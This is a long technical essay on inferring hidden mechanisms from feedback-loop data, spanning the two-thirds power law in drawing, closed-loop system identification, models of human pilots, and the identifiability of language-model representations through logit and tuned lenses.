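A long dispute about how people draw curves shows how hard it can be to apply these ideas. People slow down where a curve is tight. Catavitello, Ivanenko and colleagues (2016), in *Drawing ellipses in water*, trace this observation to the psychologist Alfred Binet, who used an electric pen in the 1890s that burned marks into the paper at a fixed rate. The marks were closer together where the line was more curved. In 1983, Francesco Lacquaniti and colleagues found that speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the radius of curvature R, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at a given point:

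v ≈ k · R^(1/3)

An eightfold increase in the radius therefore doubles the speed. Because the angular speed is then proportional to the curvature raised to the power 2/3, researchers often call this relationship the two-thirds power law. They have found it in walking, eye movements and tongue movements during speech, and many believe it reflects how the brain plans movements or how muscles and limbs carry them out.

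Marken and Shaffer argued in 2017 that the law is a behavioural illusion. Their argument starts from an equation that holds for every curved movement:

v = R^(1/3) · D^(1/3)

Here D is |ẋÿ − ẍẏ|, which combines the velocities and accelerations in the two directions of the page and is related to affine velocity. Researchers usually estimate the exponent of R without D. According to Marken and Shaffer, this biases the estimate away from its true value of 1/3, by an amount that depends on how D and R are related. They concluded that the law comes from the method of analysis, not from the mechanisms of movement.

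But the equation doesn't force anyone to follow the law. Take an ellipse that extends 2 units from its centre in one direction and 1 unit in the other, and compare two ways of drawing it. In the first, the pen oscillates smoothly in both directions, like a pair of pendulums. In the second, it moves at constant speed:

| Movement | Part of the ellipse | R | Speed v | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth oscillation | Flat side | 4 | 2 | 2 |
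| Smooth oscillation | Sharp end | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Constant speed | Flat side | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Constant speed | Sharp end | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.75 |

Every row satisfies the equation. The first movement follows the law exactly, because D is constant. The second has an exponent of zero because D rises in tight curves by just enough to cancel the effect of R. So the finding that people's exponents are usually near 1/3 is a fact about how they move, and is equivalent to saying that D changes little with curvature.

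Two replies to Marken and Shaffer made versions of this objection. Zago and colleagues argued that D depends on speed and curvature, so the equation is only an identity. They also pointed out that people's exponents vary with the shape they draw and that the orbits of planets don't follow the law. Taylor (2018), in *Comments on Marken and Shaffer*, objected that adding D to the analysis only gives back the speed one started with. This is correct, since D equals v³/R. Taylor also argued that curvature, unlike speed, depends only on the path and not on timing. Marken and Shaffer answered that the standard formula for R contains rates of change over time, but this doesn't refute his point. If a pen traces the same path twice as fast, v³ and D both increase eightfold and R stays the same.

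In their rejoinder, Marken and Shaffer confirmed that planetary orbits do not follow the law, but found that the paths of toy helicopters, Frisbees and footballs fit it well. They explained the exceptions by differences in how D varies with curvature. That explanation is true of any movement, so it can't show that a particular exponent has no physical or neural cause.

They have a stronger case that an exponent near 1/3 is weak evidence for any special mechanism if ordinary movements tend to produce such an exponent anyway. Both sides cite *Noise and the two-thirds power law*, in which Maoz, Portugaly and colleagues analysed randomly generated paths. According to Marken and Shaffer, the estimated exponents differed from the standard value by only 0.05 on average. To learn about the mechanism, researchers therefore need to see how the exponent changes when they change the conditions of movement.

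Catavitello and colleagues did this by asking ten people to draw ellipses in a tank, in air and under water. If the law depended only on the planned path and timing, the extra drag of the water should have made no difference. When people drew freehand on the bottom of the tank, the average exponent was 0.316 in air and 0.270 in water, and it was lower in water for eight of the ten. The freehand ellipses were also slightly rounder in water, which complicates the comparison. But the average also fell, from 0.340 to 0.286, when people followed the edge of a template, which kept the path the same. The exponent must therefore depend on more than the shape of the path.

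This result also indicates the limits of control in fast movement. A person with perfect feedback control of the pen's position at each moment would have cancelled the effect of the drag. People completed an ellipse every 1.5 seconds, a much higher frequency than those Powers used, so it wouldn't be surprising if they compensated only partly. The experiment also can't rule out that they intended to move differently in water.

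Other work points to a contribution from the nervous system. Hermus, Doeringer and colleagues (2020), in *Separating neural influences from peripheral mechanics*, had ten men turn a crank, which forced the hand to move in a circle. A circle has the same curvature everywhere, so the law gives no reason to expect the speed to vary. The researchers measured the forces on the handle and used a model of the arm to calculate the path the hand would have taken without those forces. This path was roughly an ellipse, and the motion along it was slowest where it curved most. The calculation relies on assumed values for the arm's stiffness and damping, which are hard to measure during movement, but the researchers repeated it with a wide range of values. Their results and the underwater drawings are compatible if both the nervous system and the mechanics of the arm contribute.

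In more complicated drawing, speed may not follow the cube root of the curve's radius. *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements* (2025) studied people drawing from memory without visual feedback, and found that speed rises more steeply with the radius in tight curves and levels off in shallow ones. This is close to what we would expect if people minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

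In Marken and Shaffer's own experiment, a person used a mouse to move a cursor in an ellipse while a computer disturbed the cursor. In a typical trial, the cursor's exponent was 0.3, close to the law's value, but the mouse's was 0.05, and curvature explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the mouse's speed on logarithmic scales. The mouse movements had to offset the disturbance, so there was no reason for them to follow the law. A control model reproduced the mouse movements with an average correlation of 0.995. But any strong control system that kept the cursor on the same path against the same disturbance would have to move the mouse in nearly the same way, so the high correlation is weaker evidence for this model than it seems.

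The experiment shows that the law need not apply to the movements a person makes to produce a curve, but the law may still reveal something about the person. The computer did not make the cursor slow down in the tight parts of the ellipse, so the slowing presumably came from the movement the person was trying to produce. In Powers's terms, the slowing would be part of a reference that changes over time, and a strong feedback loop can reveal such a reference.

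Marken and Shaffer come close to accepting this. They agree with Taylor that the control of some perception may well explain the law, and they suggest a candidate. In a 1992 experiment, Paolo Viviani and Natale Stucchi asked people to adjust a moving spot of light until its speed looked uniform. People chose exponents near 1/3, so the spot was slowing down in the curves. If people judge speed this way, they might follow the law by trying to move at what looks like a constant speed. Affine velocity would be constant in such a movement, but so might other, closely related quantities. Only further disturbances could show which of them people control.

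## How do engineers identify a component inside a feedback loop?

Engineers often need to model one component inside a feedback loop from only a record of its input and output signals. They can't always disconnect the feedback. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives the usual reasons: the component may be unstable on its own, a special experiment may cost too much, or the feedback may be an inherent part of the system.

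Engineers call the component under control the plant. Let G be the plant, u its input, y its output and v a disturbance. A controller C responds to the output, and r is an external signal added to the controller's response:

y = Gu + v

u = r − Cy

At each frequency, G and C are complex numbers. Their size gives the amplification, and their angle gives the shift in timing. For slow changes the shift is negligible, so we can treat G and C as ordinary numbers.

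Suppose y is the indoor temperature of a house relative to normal, u is the extra heating power in kilowatts and v is the effect of the weather. Each extra kilowatt warms the house by 1 degree, so G = 1, and the thermostat cuts the power by half a kilowatt for each degree of warming, so C = 0.5. If the weather alone would cool the house by 3 degrees, the thermostat adds 1 kilowatt of heating and the house ends up 2 degrees colder. An engineer with only the heating and temperature records would conclude that each kilowatt cools the house by 2 degrees.

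### What the usual estimate measures

Solving the two equations for u and y gives

u = (r − Cv) / (1 + GC)

y = (Gr + v) / (1 + GC)

The disturbance v therefore affects the plant's input as well as its output. The standard spectral estimate of G ignores this. It divides the cross-spectrum Φyu, which measures how y and u vary together at each frequency, by Φu, the power of the input. If r and v are independent, with powers Φr and Φv, then

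Φyu = (GΦr − C\*Φv) / |1 + GC|²

Φu = (Φr + |C|²Φv) / |1 + GC|²

where C\* is the complex conjugate of C. Since C\* = |C|²/C, the estimate approaches

Φyu / Φu = [Φr · G + |C|²Φv · (−1/C)] / (Φr + |C|²Φv)

This is a weighted average of G and −1/C. (The formula in Enqvist's lecture has a minus sign in the denominator, but the input spectrum given earlier in the same lecture implies a plus.) In the house, −1/C is −2. If the weather has a variance of 1, the result depends on how much the engineer varies the heating independently of the thermostat:

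| Variance of r | Weight on G | Estimate of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2.25 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| 24.75 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When the variance is 0.5, heating seems to have no effect on temperature. When r is absent, u = −Cy at every moment, so all the points lie on a line with slope −1/C. The fit is perfect, but the model describes the thermostat instead of the house. This error is closely related to the behavioural illusion.

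*Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) describes a company that modelled a metal caster, with the position of a valve as the input and the height of molten metal in the mould as the output. The company fitted its models to data from normal operation and used them to design a new controller, which worked very badly. The estimates were strongly biased towards the negative inverse of the old controller.

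In a later experiment, the engineers added a test signal to the controller's output at a few frequencies. They kept only the data at those frequencies, and the resulting model was very close to the theoretical one. Concentrating the signal makes Φr large compared with the disturbance at the chosen frequencies, without driving the whole process hard. But some bias remains if the estimate still relies on Φyu and Φu. In the house example, the bias is 30 per cent even when G has nine times the weight of −1/C.

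### Modelling the disturbance

The direct method also uses only u and y, but it models the disturbance together with the plant. It takes advantage of the delay in the loop. Suppose that heating in one hour affects the temperature in the next, and that some of the weather carries over from hour to hour:

y(t) = G u(t − 1) + v(t)

v(t) = a v(t − 1) + e(t)

Here e(t) is the new, unpredictable part of the weather, so the thermostat can't have responded to it when setting u(t − 1). If a = 0, the weather doesn't carry over, and regressing temperature on the previous hour's heating correctly gives G = 1, even without an external signal. The spectral estimate from the same record is −2 because it doesn't use the order of events.

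The regression fails if the weather persists and the engineer ignores this. With no external signal, its estimates are:

| Persistence of the weather, a | Estimate of G |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −1.94 |

Estimating a and G together avoids this bias, but without r, more than one pair of values may still fit the data. For example, if the true values are G = 1 and a = 0.8, then G = −1.6 and a = −0.5 predict the temperatures equally well. The second pair implies that heating cools the house and that the weather tends to reverse every hour. An engineer who knows that heating warms houses can reject that pair. Otherwise, the engineer can add an external signal to tell the two pairs apart.

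Enqvist says the direct method requires informative data and a model flexible enough to describe both the plant and the disturbance. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, trace the bias to the correlation between the input and the noise, and show how to set up the noise model to avoid it. The direct method doesn't require the engineer to know the controller or measure r, and if the model is right, it is the most accurate method available.

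### Using the external signal

An engineer who measures r and knows the controller can use the indirect method. The first step is to estimate how r affects y. Since r is independent of the disturbance, this is an ordinary problem without feedback, and it gives

T = G / (1 + GC)

The second step is to solve for the plant, G = T / (1 − TC). In the house, T is 2/3, so G = (2/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1. The engineer doesn't need a model of the weather, but mistakes about the controller carry over to the estimate of G. If the engineer believes that C is 0.6 when it is 0.5, the estimate is 1.11. In a loop as strong as the ones Powers studied, overstating C by 2 per cent can more than double the estimate. Enqvist warns that the controller's limits cause errors of this kind, for instance when a valve is already fully open and can't respond further.

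The joint input-output method doesn't require knowledge of the controller. The engineer estimates the effect of r on both u and y, and then divides the second by the first:

[G / (1 + GC)] / [1 / (1 + GC)] = G

In a variant called the two-stage method, the engineer first works out the part of u that r caused, then uses it as the input for an ordinary estimate of G.

The simplest version treats r as what economists call an instrument, a variable that moves the input but is unrelated to the disturbance. Taking the cross-spectrum of each term in the plant equation with r gives

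Φyr = GΦur + Φvr

The last term is zero because r and v are independent, so

G = Φyr / Φur

The same step recovers the controller. From u = r − Cy,

Φur = Φr − CΦyr, and therefore C = (Φr − Φur) / Φyr

In the house example, if r has a variance of 0.25, then Φyr and Φur are both 1/6. The first formula gives G = 1, and the second gives C = (1/4 − 1/6) / (1/6) = 0.5. Both are correct, whereas the usual estimate of G from the same signals was −0.5.

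Random behaviour by the controller does no harm if it is unrelated to r. But r must affect the output only through u and be independent of the disturbance. An engineer who turned up the heating whenever the forecast was cold would violate the second condition. Recovering C also requires knowing how r enters the loop.

A weak external signal makes the instrument's estimate of G less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples. With a variance of 0.25 for r, about 900 independent readings give a standard error of 0.1 for G. If the signal is a tenth as large, the same precision takes 100 times as many readings. The indirect and joint methods rely less on a model of the disturbance than the direct method does, but Enqvist notes that they are typically less accurate.

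Much of this theory dates from the 1970s. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) examined whether a process in a feedback loop can be identified and how accurately. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) brought the common approaches into a single framework. The related thesis *Closed-loop Identification* shows that most of these approaches are different ways of setting up one general method, which chooses the model that best predicts the next output.

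*From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks*, a later work from Paul Van den Hof's group, shows that the direct method can fail if the sensors are noisy or if related disturbances act on several signals in the loop. Its joint-direct method handles both problems by predicting several signals together and accounting for the external signals. Other work compares the methods when data is limited. For example, *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric* (2024) examines direct, indirect and joint estimates of frequency responses.

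### Why a pilot changes with the vehicle

When a person steers a vehicle, researchers want to understand the person, who acts as the controller in the feedback loop. Before the Second World War, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan had thought a mathematical study of piloted flight almost impossible, because a pilot might follow different laws with different machines. During the war, the engineer Arnold Tustin began to measure how people controlled power-driven guns. He described their response as a linear function of the error plus a remainder, later called the remnant.

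McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, illustrate the later findings with a simple tracking task. A screen shows only the error, the difference between a random-looking target signal and the vehicle's output. The person moves a stick to keep the error near zero. A computer simulates the vehicle, so the experimenter knows its dynamics exactly.

They compared several vehicles. With a pure gain, K, the stick sets the vehicle's position. With an integrator, K/s, it sets the speed, and with a double integrator, K/s², it sets the acceleration. (In this notation, dividing by s means accumulating a signal over time, and multiplying by s means taking its rate of change.) People responded to the error quite differently in each case:

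| Vehicle | Stick movement follows | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| K | the accumulated error (a lag) | 0.18 s |
| K/s | the error itself (a gain) | 0.14 s |
| K/s² | the error's rate of change (a lead) | 0.43 s |

McRuer and Krendel estimated these delays by sliding one trace over another until they matched. The last two come from a highly trained instructor pilot, but the first comes from a relatively untrained person who wasn't a pilot, so it isn't strictly comparable. Supplying a lead seems to have lengthened the instructor's delay, but the delay fell to 0.07 seconds when the vehicle was slightly unstable.

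Although the pilot's response changes, the combination of pilot and vehicle stays much the same. If P is the pilot and V the vehicle, McRuer's crossover model is

P · V = ω e^(−τs) / s

This is an integrator with a delay of τ seconds. The crossover frequency, ω, is where the combined amplification of pilot and vehicle falls to 1. The model applies near this frequency, and its two parameters still vary with the task. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2020) fits curves to earlier measurements of ω. If the target contains frequencies up to 2 radians per second, the curves give crossover frequencies of about 5.3 for the pure gain, 4.6 for the integrator and 3.3 for the double integrator.

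The pilot's measured response may change with the vehicle only because of how it is estimated. By the same algebra as before, a spectral estimate of the pilot from the error and the stick is a weighted average of P and −1/V, with the target as r and the remnant as the disturbance. If the target never moved, the estimate would be −1/V, which would change with every new vehicle even if the pilot did not.

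The suspicion is hard to dismiss from amplification alone, because P · V has size 1 at the crossover frequency, so P and −1/V have the same size there. But they differ in timing and in how they change with frequency. With a crossover frequency of 4.6 and a delay of 0.14 seconds, their angles differ by about 53 degrees. An artefact would also make the stick appear to follow the error itself for a pure gain, its rate of change for an integrator and its acceleration for a double integrator, all with the sign reversed. The observed responses are each one derivative lower and have the right sign for correcting the error.

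Researchers can also use the target as an instrument. If the remnant is unrelated to the target, they can estimate P by dividing the cross-spectrum of the stick and the target by that of the error and the target. The vehicle cancels out of this estimate, so any remaining change in P comes from the pilot.

Stability is another reason to believe that people adapt to the vehicle they are controlling. A person who moved the stick in proportion to the error would lose control of a double integrator, because any delay in the response would make the oscillations grow. People can control such a vehicle, so they must be doing something different from what they do with a single integrator.

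From these results, engineers can identify the pilot's response function for each vehicle, but the function changes with the vehicle. A response measured with an integrator would give the wrong prediction for a double integrator. The crossover model predicts better because it describes how the response adapts. It is still an approximation for trained people doing one steady task, and the same response function could come from many processes in the brain and muscles.

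### What happens when the vehicle changes suddenly

If the adaptation is real, it should take time, whereas −1/V changes as soon as the vehicle does. *Model of Human Operator Response to Step Transitions in Controlled Element Dynamics* (Weir and Phatak, 1967), a study for NASA, examined this using experiments by Jerome Elkind and colleagues. During a tracking task, the computer switched to a different vehicle without warning. It made the switch when the outputs of the old and new vehicles were nearly equal, so that no jump on the screen would reveal the change.

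When the vehicle's dynamics changed during a run, operators at first kept responding in the old way. In one run, the vehicle changed from a pure gain to an integrator, and the old response lasted about half a second. The delay is easiest to see when the direction of control reverses. In another run, the vehicle changed from 8/s² to −16/s², which doubled the stick's effect and reversed its direction. The operator's old response now increased the error, but the operator continued it for a time before abruptly reversing the stick. If the apparent response had only been −1/V, its sign would have flipped at the moment the vehicle changed.

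Weir and Phatak divide what follows into two further phases. The operator first pushes the stick hard one way and, if necessary, hard the other way, which removes the error almost as fast as possible. Once the error is small, the operator settles into the response that suits the new vehicle. In the runs with simple vehicles, the whole transition took about 3 seconds. In other experiments, people adapted to a change in gain within 2 to 3 seconds, even when they weren't aware of it.

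The evidence for the first phase is stronger than the evidence for the second. The old response is visible in the raw traces, and earlier experiments by Melvin Sadoff had found it both in flight and in a moving simulator. The near-optimal phase fits some runs well, but Weir and Phatak derived it from the same few individual runs that it explains. In the experiments with unstable vehicles, operators lost control in about half the attempts, and the analysis covers only successful runs. In two runs where the direction of control had not changed, the operators reversed the stick by mistake, perhaps because so many other trials had required it.

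The timing may also differ in real aircraft. Sadoff's pilots generally took longer to adapt in a moving cab with a centre stick, and Weir and Phatak could not explain why.

Adaptation this fast makes the usual identification methods hard to apply. The fastest part of the target signal in Elkind's experiments took about 4 seconds to complete a cycle, so people had often adapted before one cycle was over. The period before they adapted was too short to estimate a response function at each frequency, and a longer record would mix the old response with the new one. Weir and Phatak therefore used the time traces of individual runs, which showed the order of events.

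## What do a neural network's outputs determine about its internal representations?

When a language model predicts a single word, its output has no effect on its input, so the problem is again an output channel in series. Here engineers designed the channel, and anyone can look up its form even without access to its weights. Knowing the form removes most of the ambiguity about the model's last internal state, but not about the earlier layers.

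### From internal state to word

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text x, the model's layers compute a list of M numbers, the final internal state s = f(x). The unembedding then assigns a score, or logit, to every token in the vocabulary. It holds a list of M numbers u(y) for each token y, and the logit is the sum of the products of matching entries:

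ℓ(y) = u(y) · s

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y) = e^ℓ(y) / (the sum of e^ℓ over all tokens)

Finally, a sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities.

A single sampled token reveals little about the distribution it came from, and repeated sampling from the same input text recovers the distribution slowly. Measuring a probability of 50 per cent to within a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 2,500 samples, and a token with a probability of one in a million will usually not appear in 100,000 samples. If the sampler always picks the most likely token, repetition doesn't help, because the output shows only which logit is largest.

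Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5. Adding one fixed vector to every u(y) also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts every logit by the same amount. The probabilities do determine the differences between logits, since log[p(a)/p(b)] = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b).

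The unembedding hides the coordinates of the state. Suppose another model has the state As instead of s, where A is an invertible matrix, and multiplies each u(y) by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, the transpose of the inverse. Every logit stays the same:

((A⁻¹)ᵀu(y)) · (As) = u(y) · s

This is the general ambiguity described at the start, where the function t is now a matrix. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) describes it in networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. If the decoder, which reconstructs the data, can be any function, then t can be any invertible function. A language model's unembedding can only multiply and add, which severely limits t.

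### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved how severe the limit is. Suppose two models have states of the same size M and give every token the same probability after every text. Under a diversity condition, their final states then differ only by an invertible matrix, which is the same for all texts:

f′(x) = A f(x)

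The result covers language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, as well as many image classifiers.

The proof compares two tokens, a and b. The sum in the softmax cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, so

log[p(a)/p(b)] = (u(a) − u(b)) · f(x)

Since the other model gives the same probabilities,

(u(a) − u(b)) · f(x) = (u′(a) − u′(b)) · f′(x)

Take M pairs of tokens and write the differences between their unembedding vectors as the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

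f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x)

The matrix in front of f(x) contains only unembedding vectors, so it can't depend on the text.

The diversity condition makes L and L′ invertible. It requires M pairs of tokens whose differences point in linearly independent directions, so there must be at least M + 1 tokens. Language models easily have enough tokens. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000, while the states of its smallest version have 768 dimensions.

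The proof also shows how to calculate a linear transformation of the final state f(x) without access to the model's internals. The M log ratios are such a transformation, so a tester needs only the exact probabilities of a suitable set of M + 1 tokens. This makes the theorem less impressive as a way to learn about the model's workings, because under the diversity condition the final state contains no information about the text that isn't already in the full set of probabilities.

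Someone testing a language model gets thousands of probabilities per text and knows the form of the function that converts the model's internal representations into those probabilities. Psychologists using magnitude estimation have to guess the form of the equivalent function from one number per stimulus.

### Same predictions, different angles

Take two models with two-dimensional states and a vocabulary of three tokens: "tea", "coffee" and "water". In model 1, their unembedding vectors are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). To get the states of model 2, add twice the second number to the first. To compensate, its unembedding vectors are (2, −4), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Both models give these probabilities for three texts:

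| Text | Tea | Coffee | Water | State in model 1 | State in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Researchers often compare states by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for states in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In model 1, text 1 has a similarity of 0 to text 2 and 0.71 to text 3, which seems sensible because the model predicts "tea" as the most likely word after both texts 1 and 3. Model 2 makes the same predictions, but the similarities are 0.89 and −0.71, so text 1 looks more like text 2, after which the model predicts "coffee".

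Distances and individual coordinates are equally arbitrary, so we can't infer from the outputs that a particular entry of the state represents a particular feature. But a linear map keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. If a straight boundary separates English texts from French ones in model 1, some straight boundary also separates them in model 2.

### Which linear properties do equivalent models share?

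Researchers have found many such linear patterns in language models. For instance, the step from the vector for "easy" to the one for "easiest" is often parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) asked which of these patterns, if they hold in one model, must hold in every model with the same output distribution.

Marconato and colleagues first extended the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have states of different sizes. They show that when two models give equal outputs, only the parts of their states that affect the probabilities must match up to a linear map. For example, suppose each state has three numbers, and the unembedding vectors of all tokens have the same third entry. The third number in the state then adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels that amount. The third number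 can therefore vary with the text in any way, even a highly non-linear one, without affecting the output.

Within that part, several linear properties hold either in all equivalent models or in none. One is linear probing, defined here using a question appended to the text. Suppose a simple linear classifier, applied to the model's state after a text, recovers the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if someone appended "Is the text written in English?". Under the theorem's conditions, every model with the same outputs has such a classifier. The probe's success therefore reflects a regularity in the output distribution and doesn't depend on the model's internal coordinates.

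The outputs also determine whether the two steps above are parallel in the part of the space that matters. They are parallel there exactly when the log ratio of "easy" to "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the log ratio of "lucky" to "luckiest" after every text. Outside that part, an equivalent model could bend the vectors in any direction. Large distortions of this kind would dominate plots of the directions in which the vectors vary most, yet researchers keep seeing parallel steps in those plots. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that training makes some equivalent models more likely than others. In the second case, the regularity would come from training and not from the outputs alone.

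### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained models almost never have exactly the same output distribution, so the theorem has limited practical use unless similar outputs imply similar states. Whether they do depends on the measure of output similarity. A standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the log ratio between two models' probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under one of them. Rare tokens therefore contribute little to the divergence, but the proof relies on the log ratios of both rare and common tokens.

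Suppose two image classifiers both label a photo "cat" with 99.99 per cent probability. One gives "ship" 0.01 per cent and "truck" 0.0001 per cent, and the other swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.0005, but the log ratio of "ship" to "truck" is 4.6 in one classifier and −4.6 in the other.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their internal states. In the paper's construction, the first model's states form a cluster for each likely token, and the second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement. Making the unembedding vectors longer concentrates the probability on the likeliest token, so the probabilities that the rearrangement changes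 become smaller. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related states and 0 for uncorrelated ones, never exceeded 0.001.

They found something similar when they trained the same image classifier twice. In one run, the states for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in the other between those for automobiles and horses. The two runs performed almost equally well, but the correlation between their states was 0.55. Their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar states, but it doesn't show how often nearly equal outputs come with dissimilar states in practice. On a simpler task, wider networks learned more similar states, so such cases may be less common in large models.

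A better measure is the distance between the logits themselves, after subtracting each model's average logit. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that a small enough logit distance does guarantee nearly linearly related states. The KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no probability falls below some minimum τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL divergence

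With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the divergence is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.0001 then allows a squared logit distance of over 2,000, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful for a language model.

The 2026 paper tested the difference with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Some students were trained to minimise the KL divergence and others to minimise the difference in logits. On an artificial task with seven labels, all of them reached 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the correlation with the teacher's states was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On photographs in 100 classes, the correlations were 0.52 and about 0.77 respectively. On images of birds, a linear classifier predicted attributes such as crest colour fairly well from the logit students'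 states, but barely better than chance from the KL students' states.

Part of the gap may come from the logit students being better trained overall, since on the artificial task and the birds they also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. Even so, a tester who sees only samples, or only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, usually lacks the log ratios that determine the state.

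### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the last state before the unembedding. In a test on about 2,000 sentences, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the models' final states were much closer to linearly related than their states in three earlier layers. An earlier state passes through more non-linear layers before the output, so the next layer can undo a change to it, even a non-linear one.

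Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, obtained a result for earlier layers by restricting the later ones. If the network's outputs are identifiable and the layers between the state and the output change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then two trained networks have the same state up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation, plus an error proportional to √(2L + L²). A rotation preserves angles, so it could not produce the reversal in the tea and coffee example. But the error bound shrinks slowly as L falls. Cutting L from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the square root only from 0.46 to 0.14. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, although common training techniques push networks towards it.

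They also distinguish statistical identifiability, which means getting the same representation every time, from structural identifiability, which means getting one that matches the real causes of the data. Two networks could have identical representations that mix an object's size with its distance, which would satisfy only the first. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, can remove much of the remaining rotation, but matching the real causes requires assumptions about how the data arise. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) contains a theorem that, under such assumptions, training a sufficiently large network to classify recovers the underlying variables up to a linear mixture. Knowing how the causes change over time also helps, but it can leave some ambiguity. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, a network receives a video of bouncing balls. The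 laws of motion are the same in metres and inches, so they can't determine the unit.

We can infer little about the algorithms two models use from the fact that their final states are equal. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's parameters but not its function, and the theorem even applies to models with different architectures and numbers of layers. Suppose one model looks up the products of two-digit numbers in a stored table and another calculates them. If they give the same probabilities for every such question, and the diversity condition holds, their final states are linearly related on all of these questions. The comparison doesn't cover three-digit numbers, for which the table has no entries, so the models' outputs and final states may disagree there.

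## Does looking inside the network remove the problem?

Anyone who has a network's weights can record its internal states directly, without going through the softmax or the sampler. They can also change a state during a run and observe the effect on the output, which experiments on inputs and outputs alone don't allow. But a recorded state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no one can interpret it until some procedure turns it into words, labels or effects on the output. That procedure is another output channel, and although the investigator chose it and knows its exact form, a poor choice can still produce results that reflect the procedure instead of the network.

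### Reading words from earlier layers

In most language models, each layer adds something to a running state h. For layer ℓ,

h(ℓ + 1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

where F is the layer's own computation. After the last layer, the model rescales the state to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U to get the logits. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied these last two steps to earlier layers as well:

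logit lens = U · norm(h(ℓ))

This amounts to deleting all the later layers. It gives a ranking of words at each layer, and in GPT-2 the ranking moves fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction.

However, the unembedding fits only the coordinates of the final state, and earlier layers may use different ones. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens fails for several models. In two of them, the top word in more than half the layers was often the word the model had last read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some words. Its average word probabilities differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the same measure gave only 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model.

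Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens = U · norm(A h(ℓ) + b)

The matrix A changes the coordinates, and the vector b approximates what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained A and b to make the result match the model's final probabilities. This removed most of the bias and made next-word predictions much better in every model family they tried.

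The correction could be revealing what a layer contains or doing computation that the model does in later layers. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is". Layer 10 might already hold "Paris" in unfamiliar coordinates, which the correction translates. Or layer 10 might hold only "France" and "capital", with layer 20 looking up the city. The correction can learn that "France" and "capital" each raise the score of "Paris", so it shows "Paris" at layer 10 in this case too. It adds no information about the text, because everything it uses is in the layer's state, but it does add a step of computation. A reader would then conclude that the model looks up the city ten layers earlier than it does.

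Belrose and colleagues train the correction on the model's own predictions because a correction trained on the right answers could learn facts that the model hasn't learned. Their method still rewards the correction for predicting the model's answer in advance, which is the problem in the Paris example.

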